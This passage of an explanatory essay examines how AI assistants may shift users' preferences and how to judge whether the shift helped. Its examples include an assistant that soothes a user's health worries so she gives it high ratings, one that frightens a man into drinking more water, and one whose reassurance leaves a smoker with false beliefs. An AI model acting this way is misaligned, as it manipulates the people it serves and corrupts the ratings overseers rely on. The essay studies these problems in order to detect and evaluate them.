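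The natural-shifts objective has the same problem. Without the assistant, Derek would never become a poet, so he would never stop wanting to be one, and the assistant would again use only the ambitious Derek's scores. The privileged objective also has this problem if the designer decides that the ambitious Derek is the true Derek.

Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so his misery alone doesn't prove that the assistant has failed him. Plenty of writers hate the work in a bad month and would be sorry if somebody had let them quit. But if he has asked to stop in every calm conversation for a year, he no longer has the ambition, and the assistant is making him unhappy for the sake of something he doesn't want.

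### Why unanimity often permits only inaction

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes this test if every reward function the person could come to have gives it an expected score at least as high as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here π is the assistant's policy and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The assistant then chooses a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy scores at least as high for every version of the person and higher for at least one.

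This protects Derek from becoming a poet, because the unhappy poet he would become can veto the change. But it leaves Alice's assistant able to do very little. On Monday, Alice rates having a burger on Tuesday at −2, and on Tuesday evening she rates it at +1 (6 minus 5). If she won't get a burger unless the assistant orders it, her Monday self vetoes the order. If she would order one herself, her Tuesday self vetoes any attempt to stop her.

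In four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, an assistant following ParetoUD does nothing or, for a news feed, keeps showing the usual news. In the fifth, the assistant persuades a man to drink more water by making him anxious about dehydration, and the researchers are unsure whether that is acceptable. Even unanimous approval of a policy doesn't show that the person would accept the method.

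Requiring every version of Alice to agree to a plan would also give a veto to versions that could exist only if the assistant behaved badly, such as an Alice it had talked out of caring about her health. A smoker in the middle of a craving would veto many plans for quitting, so requiring unanimity would rule out much of the help people ask for.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off between making the assistant so cautious that it is often useless and making contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable, some of which will be wrong. The researchers are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. That fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to hold an assistant to the standards of its role. One profession already has rules for helping people who expect to change their minds.

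### How psychiatric patients bind themselves

During a manic episode, a person with bipolar disorder may spend her savings and refuse treatment that she would want when well. A self-binding directive lets her consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens, and to ignore him when he begged for release.

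The patient signs the self-binding directive with her treatment team while she is well, and she can't revoke it in the circumstances it covers (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*). It might take effect when her partner or a friend notices certain behaviour. Compulsory treatment normally requires a risk of significant harm to health, and the financial and social damage often happens before that point (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023).

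The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of research from three countries, the patient must be at least 16, and an independent physician must check that she can make the decision. The directive must specify what triggers it, how long the compulsory care may last and when it must stop.

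Under Dutch law, an earlier wish doesn't automatically override a later one. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that doctors can override an advance refusal of treatment when the patient meets the legal criteria for compulsory care.

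Few Dutch patients have a directive, and doctors rarely use one as the basis for compulsory care, partly because of paperwork. Authorisation can take more than four weeks, a long time in a manic episode. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023), which shares its title with the three-country comparison, reports interviews with seven patients who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient said that she never became dangerous enough for doctors to admit her without a directive. The policy expert had seen directives work as reminders, and some patients agreed to continue treatment voluntarily just because they had one. The study recruited only people with experience of directives, so it provides little evidence about patients who wouldn't want one.

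A larger survey included some of those patients. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed answers that 932 people with bipolar disorder gave in 2017. Of them, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea and 10% were against it. Of the 463 supporters whose reasons were clear enough to analyse, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions.

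The survey probably overstates support for self-binding. Only about 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The question asked whether others should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with, but didn't mention forced treatment. An earlier report on the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment, and so knew what they would be agreeing to, and among those who trusted mental health services.

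These directives give less support to refusing Alice than they might seem to. Most people who explained their answers assumed that a directive would apply only once they could no longer make decisions about treatment. Alice is hungry and tired, but she knows what she is ordering. Her rule also has no end date, and nobody independent checked it.

### Does the earlier self have a right to decide?

Critics of self-binding directives object that consent given in the past can expire. In a well-known example of Parfit's, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a large estate and signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which can be cancelled only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to, because he thinks a man without his ideals would no longer be him. If he is right and he later loses his ideals, the land he is giving away will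 belong to a different person.

Most people who lapse are obviously still the same person, so the everyday objection to holding them to the plan is simply that people have a right to change their minds and an adult's latest instruction should count. One person in the bipolar survey wrote that even when mad, they "have the right to make decisions even if they are bad ones". Another said they enjoy being manic and get a lot done, and that psychiatrists wouldn't believe them.

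But if Monday's Alice is wrong to decide for Tuesday's, it is hard to see why Tuesday's Alice may decide for Wednesday's, who has to live with the health problems. People also lose some control over their lives if nobody will hold them to their plans. One supporter of directives, who had consented to being detained by staff if needed, wrote that "it gives back the power to me".

The earlier and later requests both have some claim, but coming first is a poor reason to prefer one. If a woman with anorexia tells her assistant to refuse any order for a proper meal, and three days later asks it for pasta, it should order the pasta at once, even though she made the rule first and was calm when she made it. Self-binding directives favour a patient's earlier wish because the patient was well when she expressed it. An assistant should give weight to an earlier request for similar reasons, such as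 that the person saw more clearly what she valued or was better able to weigh the consequences when she made it.

### Comply, remind, delay or refuse

An assistant can obey, refuse, remind the person of the plan and then comply, or make them wait. The table shows where each response works best.

| Response | Stakes of dropping the plan | Can the person undo it? | Agreed exit rule | Can they get the thing elsewhere? |
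|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Low | Easily | Stop at any time | Hardly matters |
| Remind and comply | Low to moderate | Mostly | Stop after one question | Usually |
| Delay | High | With difficulty | Wait before the change takes effect | Not immediately |
| Refuse | Usually high | Perhaps never | No exit before a set date, except in an emergency | Preferably, so that a refusal doesn't trap them |

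If the man who is learning to like mushrooms decides after six tastings that he has had enough, the assistant should stop without asking whether he is sure, which would be nagging. The man loses at most the chance to acquire a taste for mushrooms, and he can start again whenever he wants.

Under the scroller's agreement, the assistant may ask once whether she is skipping a night or ending the plan. If she writes "stop the reminders" at twenty to twelve, it could reply, "You asked for these until 9 November. Shall I stop for tonight or for good?" It then does whatever she says. The question takes only a few seconds to answer if she has changed her mind, and it gives her a chance to notice if she is having a lapse.

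The assistant shouldn't keep asking. Zheng and Choe cite research in which TikTok's reminders to stop watching made users feel the app was threatening their freedom. A second reminder would also break the agreement.

Present bias explains why a delay can work. If Alice's assistant will only order a burger for the next day, both the burger and her health are in the future again. She compares the burger's value of 3 with her health's value of 5 and decides to skip it. If she has really changed her mind, she will still want the burger tomorrow, and she has lost only a day.

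A day's wait is rather heavy-handed for one burger, but it makes more sense when someone wants to remove a safeguard. Suppose a man has had his assistant block payments to gambling sites, and at two in the morning he asks it to lift the block. He could lose his rent by morning and never get it back, while waiting until the afternoon would do him very little harm. The assistant should enforce the wait only if he agreed to it when he set up the block. Otherwise, it can suggest that he sleep on it, but it should not keep him from his own money.

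Britain's gambling self-exclusion scheme, GAMSTOP, is an example of a refusal agreed in advance. People ban themselves from licensed gambling sites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. The possible losses are large, the person knows how long the ban lasts, and the ban covers only gambling. An assistant that refuses to drop a plan needs similar limits.

The assistant's response should depend a lot on whether the person can get the thing elsewhere. If Alice has a delivery app on her phone, a refusal delays her by about a minute, which won't stop her if she is determined but may make her reconsider. If she is housebound and the assistant is her only way of buying food, a refusal is much more likely to stop her, and it would come close to coercion. In that case, the assistant should remind her of the rule and place the order, unless she has lost the ability to decide.

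On an ordinary evening, when Alice can order a burger herself from the app on her phone, the assistant has good reason to refuse to order it because she asked for that help. It could say, "You asked me to say no to this, so I won't order it. You can still order it yourself. If you want to end the rule, tell me tomorrow and I will." Refusing to place the order is much milder than preventing her from getting a burger. If she had asked only for help eating better, she would not have agreed to refusals, so the assistant should remind her of that goal and then place the order.

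Some people will reasonably think that even this refusal is too much, since Alice is an adult and it is her dinner, so the refusal should last one evening at most. If she says the next morning that she is done with the diet, the assistant should end the rule without arguing. If she says tonight that her doctor has told her to stop dieting, the assistant should take her word for it and place the order.

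An emergency overrides everything the person agreed to. If Alice has diabetes and her blood sugar is dangerously low, she may need a sugary drink within minutes. The assistant should tell her to have whatever sugar is in the house and to get medical help if she isn't recovering, and it shouldn't mention the diet.

Much of the difficulty arises because Alice first told the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food without saying how long the rule should last or how she could change it. The assistant could have asked her that day what to do if she later wanted to drop the plan. She might have told it to refuse fast-food orders on weekday evenings until the end of November, but to let her cancel the rule on any morning and to ignore the rule whenever she was ill.

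## Judging whether the change succeeded

Alice's assistant could also end her struggle with fast food without ever refusing an order. It could soothe her worries about her health, as it does in Carroll and colleagues' story. Suppose that a year later she orders a burger most evenings and feels no guilt. If the company surveys her, she sincerely gives the assistant five stars.

Alice's five-star rating is sincere, but it is weak evidence of success. She would also have given five stars if the assistant had helped her enjoy vegetables, so the company can't tell from the rating whether it did. She is also no longer judging by the standards she had when she asked for help, because the assistant changed them.

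### When people's standards change

Health researchers have a similar problem with patients' reports, since some people with life-threatening illnesses say their quality of life is stable or improving. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes three changes that can lead to such reports. A person's scale can change. Someone who rates his back pain 5 out of 10 might rate the same pain 3 after suffering the far worse pain of a kidney stone. A person's priorities can change, so that friendships matter more to him than physical fitness. His idea of what he is rating can also change, just as Alice might come to think that "eating well" means enjoying her dinner.

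In 1979, Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. Howard attributed this to a change in their standards. He proposed a "then-test", in which people rate both how dogmatic they are now and how dogmatic they were before the programme, after completing it. Both ratings should then use the same standards.

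The then-test would be misleading for Alice because it uses her new standards for both ratings. She might now say there was never much wrong with her diet. The test also relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved tend to remember their past as worse than it was.

Help that works through conversation may change people's standards more than medicine does. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial of 155 patients in which standards changed more after psychotherapy than after antidepressants. The change made patients underestimate their improvement, so this kind of error can also make help look less effective than it was.

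A fixed reference can reveal some of these changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that people on a website for comparing AI models judged unchanged models steadily more harshly from 2023 to 2024. The drift affected the models alike, so the researchers could remove it by comparing models with unchanged ones rated in the same period. An assistant could similarly ask a smoker to rate her own craving and that of an invented smoker whose description never changes. If her rating of the invented smoker drops by two points between March and September, a two-point drop in her rating of her own craving may only mean that she is using the scale differently.

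People's satisfaction also depends on how agreeable the assistant is. Users in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated their satisfaction with an ordinary assistant 4.41 out of 5 and with a more objective one 3.76. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people, if anything, slightly disliked a chatbot that flattered them more than usual. Developers may already have found roughly the amount of flattery users like. If so, an assistant that was franker with Alice would score lower on a satisfaction survey.

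### Two ways to end an inner conflict

Alice craves burgers and wishes she didn't. An assistant can end this conflict by weakening the craving or by removing her wish to be rid of it. Either way, she would get the same score on a survey about inner conflict.

Removing the wish isn't always wrong, and Franklin and colleagues think a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. But Alice's wish was a response to health problems she still has.

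*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that a ranking of someone's preferences can't show whether she reconsidered what matters to her or drifted under pressure, because it doesn't include her reasons. Alice might give the same ranking, burgers above salad, because her doctor has told her she is well or because her assistant has stopped her worrying.

### The five limits in Constructive Alignment

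Kanwal and Tran try to judge the whole course of a change. Their framework, Constructive Alignment, represents a person's preferences at time t as a state, θ_t, with four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments about who she is, and values. They place higher-order preferences in the third layer. A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of changes in her preferences, beliefs, and circumstances as the assistant acts. Under the framework, the assistant should improve her well-being while staying within five limits.

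| Limit on | What the assistant must avoid | Soothed Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Inner conflict | Too much disagreement between layers | Passes if the soothing is quick |
| Later rejection | A result she rejects when she looks back | Passes |
| Belief distortion | Making her factual beliefs less accurate | Fails if the assistant misled her |
| Manipulation | Changing her preferences too much or too fast | Depends on the comparison |
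| Loss of agency | Closing off her options when it is unsure what she wants | Probably fails |

The formula for inner conflict is:

J_coh(τ) = Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t)

The sum runs from t = 0 to T, the end of the period. D_coh measures how much the layers disagree at time t, given her circumstances and beliefs, s_t. The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1, and a value below 1 gives later disagreement less weight. The total must stay within a tolerance that the designer chooses.

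One possible measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose Alice's wants favour a burger over a salad with probability 0.9, and her values favour the burger with probability 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1. It falls to zero if soothing her raises the probability for her values to 0.9, but also if weakening her craving lowers the probability for her wants to 0.1.

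Soothing can even score better under the formula than losing the craving. Suppose the conflict stays at 0.53 every evening until it ends, and γ is 1. If soothing takes 10 evenings and losing the craving takes 60, the totals are about 5 and 32, so only soothing is acceptable with a tolerance of 10.

The formula for later rejection, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, is:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

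D_refl measures how dissatisfied Alice is with the whole trajectory, judged by her final preferences, θ_T. This total must also stay within a tolerance. Soothed Alice passes because the soothing changed the preferences she judges by, leaving her with no regrets. An assistant trained on final reward gains in the same way when it changes the person who scores it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when the period ends, and suggest checking for regret over a longer window. For example, if Alice has a heart attack in five years, she may judge her contented year very differently.

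The belief limit rules out some soothing. Suppose Alice's doctor puts her chance of developing diabetes at 30%, and she accepts this at first but now believes it is 10%. Her error has grown from 0 to 20 percentage points. But the limit covers only factual beliefs, so an assistant could stay within it by keeping her well informed while persuading her not to care about the risk.

The limit on manipulation, or "bounded influence", restricts how far and how fast Alice's expected preferences may move from those she would have under a baseline policy. If the baseline is no assistance, and Alice would have gone on wishing to eat better, then soothing her and curing her craving both move her a long way from it, even though she asked for the cure. If the baseline is a good dietitian's help, only the cure leaves her close to it. The verdict therefore depends largely on the choice of baseline. Kanwal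 and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction, because an addict's existing path may already be harmful.

They describe the last limit without a formula. Alice can still order a salad any evening, but if an assistant calms her every worry, she is less likely to reconsider.

Kanwal and Tran present no data, and the framework is untested. To apply it, an evaluator would have to repeatedly measure a person's beliefs and each layer of her preferences, and estimate how both would have developed under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to define the layers and the two D measures, how large the tolerances should be, and which baseline to use. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a pass-or-fail test for assistants.

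### Six measures and two smokers

An evaluator can get much of the benefit by taking a few simple measures and keeping them separate. Two invented smokers, Ruth and Colin, show why. Both were smoking 15 cigarettes a day in March, when they asked an assistant to help them stop. Their scores are from September.

| Measure | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (cigarettes a day) | 15 → 0 | 15 → 15 |
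| Craving (0–10) | 8 → 6 | 8 → 8 |
| Approval by the standards recorded in March (0–10) | 8 | 1 |
| Approval now (0–10) | 6 | 9 |
| Accuracy of beliefs (correct answers out of 5) | 4 → 5 | 4 → 2 |
| Ability to continue without the assistant | Didn't smoke during a month without it | Began worrying about smoking again during a month without it |

A breath test confirms that Ruth hasn't smoked recently. Her rating of the invented smoker's craving hasn't changed, so her own craving has probably weakened a little.

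The third measure has to be prepared in advance, so in March the assistant asked both of them to rate four possible endings. Each gave 10 to not smoking and not craving, 8 to not smoking but still craving, 3 to smoking and still wishing to stop, and 1 to smoking and no longer minding. They rated the last ending below the third because someone who still wishes to stop may try again. In September, the evaluator only has to work out which ending each of them reached and look up its score, so nobody has to ask Colin to imagine what he would have thought in March.

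Showing people what they wrote is still worthwhile. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave. Everyone could edit their description, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Some may have agreed just to be consistent, and views about AI may be more stable than a wish to stop smoking. Rating endings in advance also works badly for someone who wants to learn to love opera, because she doesn't yet know what the best one would be like.

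Ruth's result is a success because she asked to stop smoking, has stopped, and can manage without the assistant. Her approval now is only 6 because she is tired of resisting cigarettes, so the assistant could suggest that she ask a doctor about medicine for the craving. The same scores would be disappointing if she had quit years ago and asked only to lose the craving.

Colin's result is a failure, although he would score higher than Ruth on a satisfaction survey. He still smokes, and he now believes his lungs are past saving and that stopping at his age is pointless. His contentment depends on those false beliefs and on regular reassurance from the assistant. Adding up his scores would let his contentment offset the false beliefs that produced it.

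Suppose instead that Colin is 86, answers all five questions correctly, and still doesn't mind smoking after a month away from the assistant. He says it is one of the few pleasures he has left. His approval scores are the same as before, but now the most likely explanation is that he has changed his mind. The assistant didn't help him quit, and he no longer wants it to. Judging him only by what he wanted in March would hold him to a wish he has given up.

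The belief questions can miss soothing that involves no false statements. An assistant could change the subject whenever Colin mentions his cough, for example, and he might still score five out of five. So when the two approval scores are far apart, an evaluator also needs to read a sample of the conversations, with Colin's permission.

Needing the assistant isn't necessarily a bad result unless the person wanted to manage alone. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has satellite navigation hasn't lost any power over her life by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

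An assistant can also change how much people want to rely on it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people had daily personal conversations with an AI for a month, and the share who preferred to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. Among those who talked to it about other things, the share went from 20.2% to 19.0%. The groups started at different levels, but they still differed after the researchers adjusted for that.

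### How long to wait, and what to compare

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) show how much an early rating can mislead. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to versions that sought a relationship by being warm and sharing supposed feelings, and others to colder ones. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

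Over the month, the warm versions became less appealing, yet people grew sadder about their conversations ending, and there was no detectable benefit to their mental or social health. Someone can want a thing more while enjoying it less, which is a good reason to measure craving and approval separately.

The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so a survey on the final day may reflect feelings about parting as well as about the result. For a smoker, an evaluator could take measurements when the help ends, after a month without the assistant, and again after six months and a year. Most of the chatbot trials were much shorter than that. But even a year is too short for Alice, whose diet may take years to harm her, so her evaluator should check blood tests as well as ask how she feels.

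The evaluator also needs a comparison group. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered the final survey a month later, which helps separate the effects of repeated use from those of a first conversation and a month of ordinary life. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal situations with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, while a fourth group used no AI. With groups like these, an evaluator could see whether Alice's contentment comes from help in general or from flattery.

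The evaluator should compare how many people reached each ending, since an average can combine people like Ruth with people like Colin. Suppose that, of 1,000 smokers with the assistant, 300 quit and 100 still smoke but stop minding. Of 1,000 without it, 200 quit and 50 still smoke but stop minding. If everyone in these four groups is satisfied and nobody else is, the assistant has added 150 satisfied people, 50 of whom still smoke.

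### Who should judge

A company that sells an assistant has an interest in counting all 150. Carroll and colleagues expect economic incentives to often conflict with users' well-being. The company should publish its measures and follow-up dates before the trial begins, so it can't switch to reporting satisfaction if the quit rate is poor. Kirk and colleagues registered their main trial in advance.

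The six measures need different judges. Only Ruth can say how much she craves a cigarette and whether she now approves of the result. A breath test is better evidence than her own report of whether she has smoked recently, and a doctor with no stake in the product should write the questions about health. Someone outside the company should keep the ratings from March and match each person to an ending, without knowing which assistant that person used.

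Research by a developer can still be valuable. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations that outsiders couldn't have obtained, and they published findings that don't flatter Anthropic's product. They also released their prompts so that others could compare different companies' assistants. But they examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow someone like Alice through a year of soothing. Kirk and colleagues, who work mostly at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, followed people over time, but they used a modified version of the AI model Llama rather than an assistant people had chosen.

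A better study would combine the two approaches. A company would give outside researchers access to its real assistant and to the records of users who agree to take part, and the researchers could publish whatever they found. Users should see their own results too. Alice may look at the ratings she gave at the start and say she no longer cares about them, or ask the assistant why it stopped mentioning her health.
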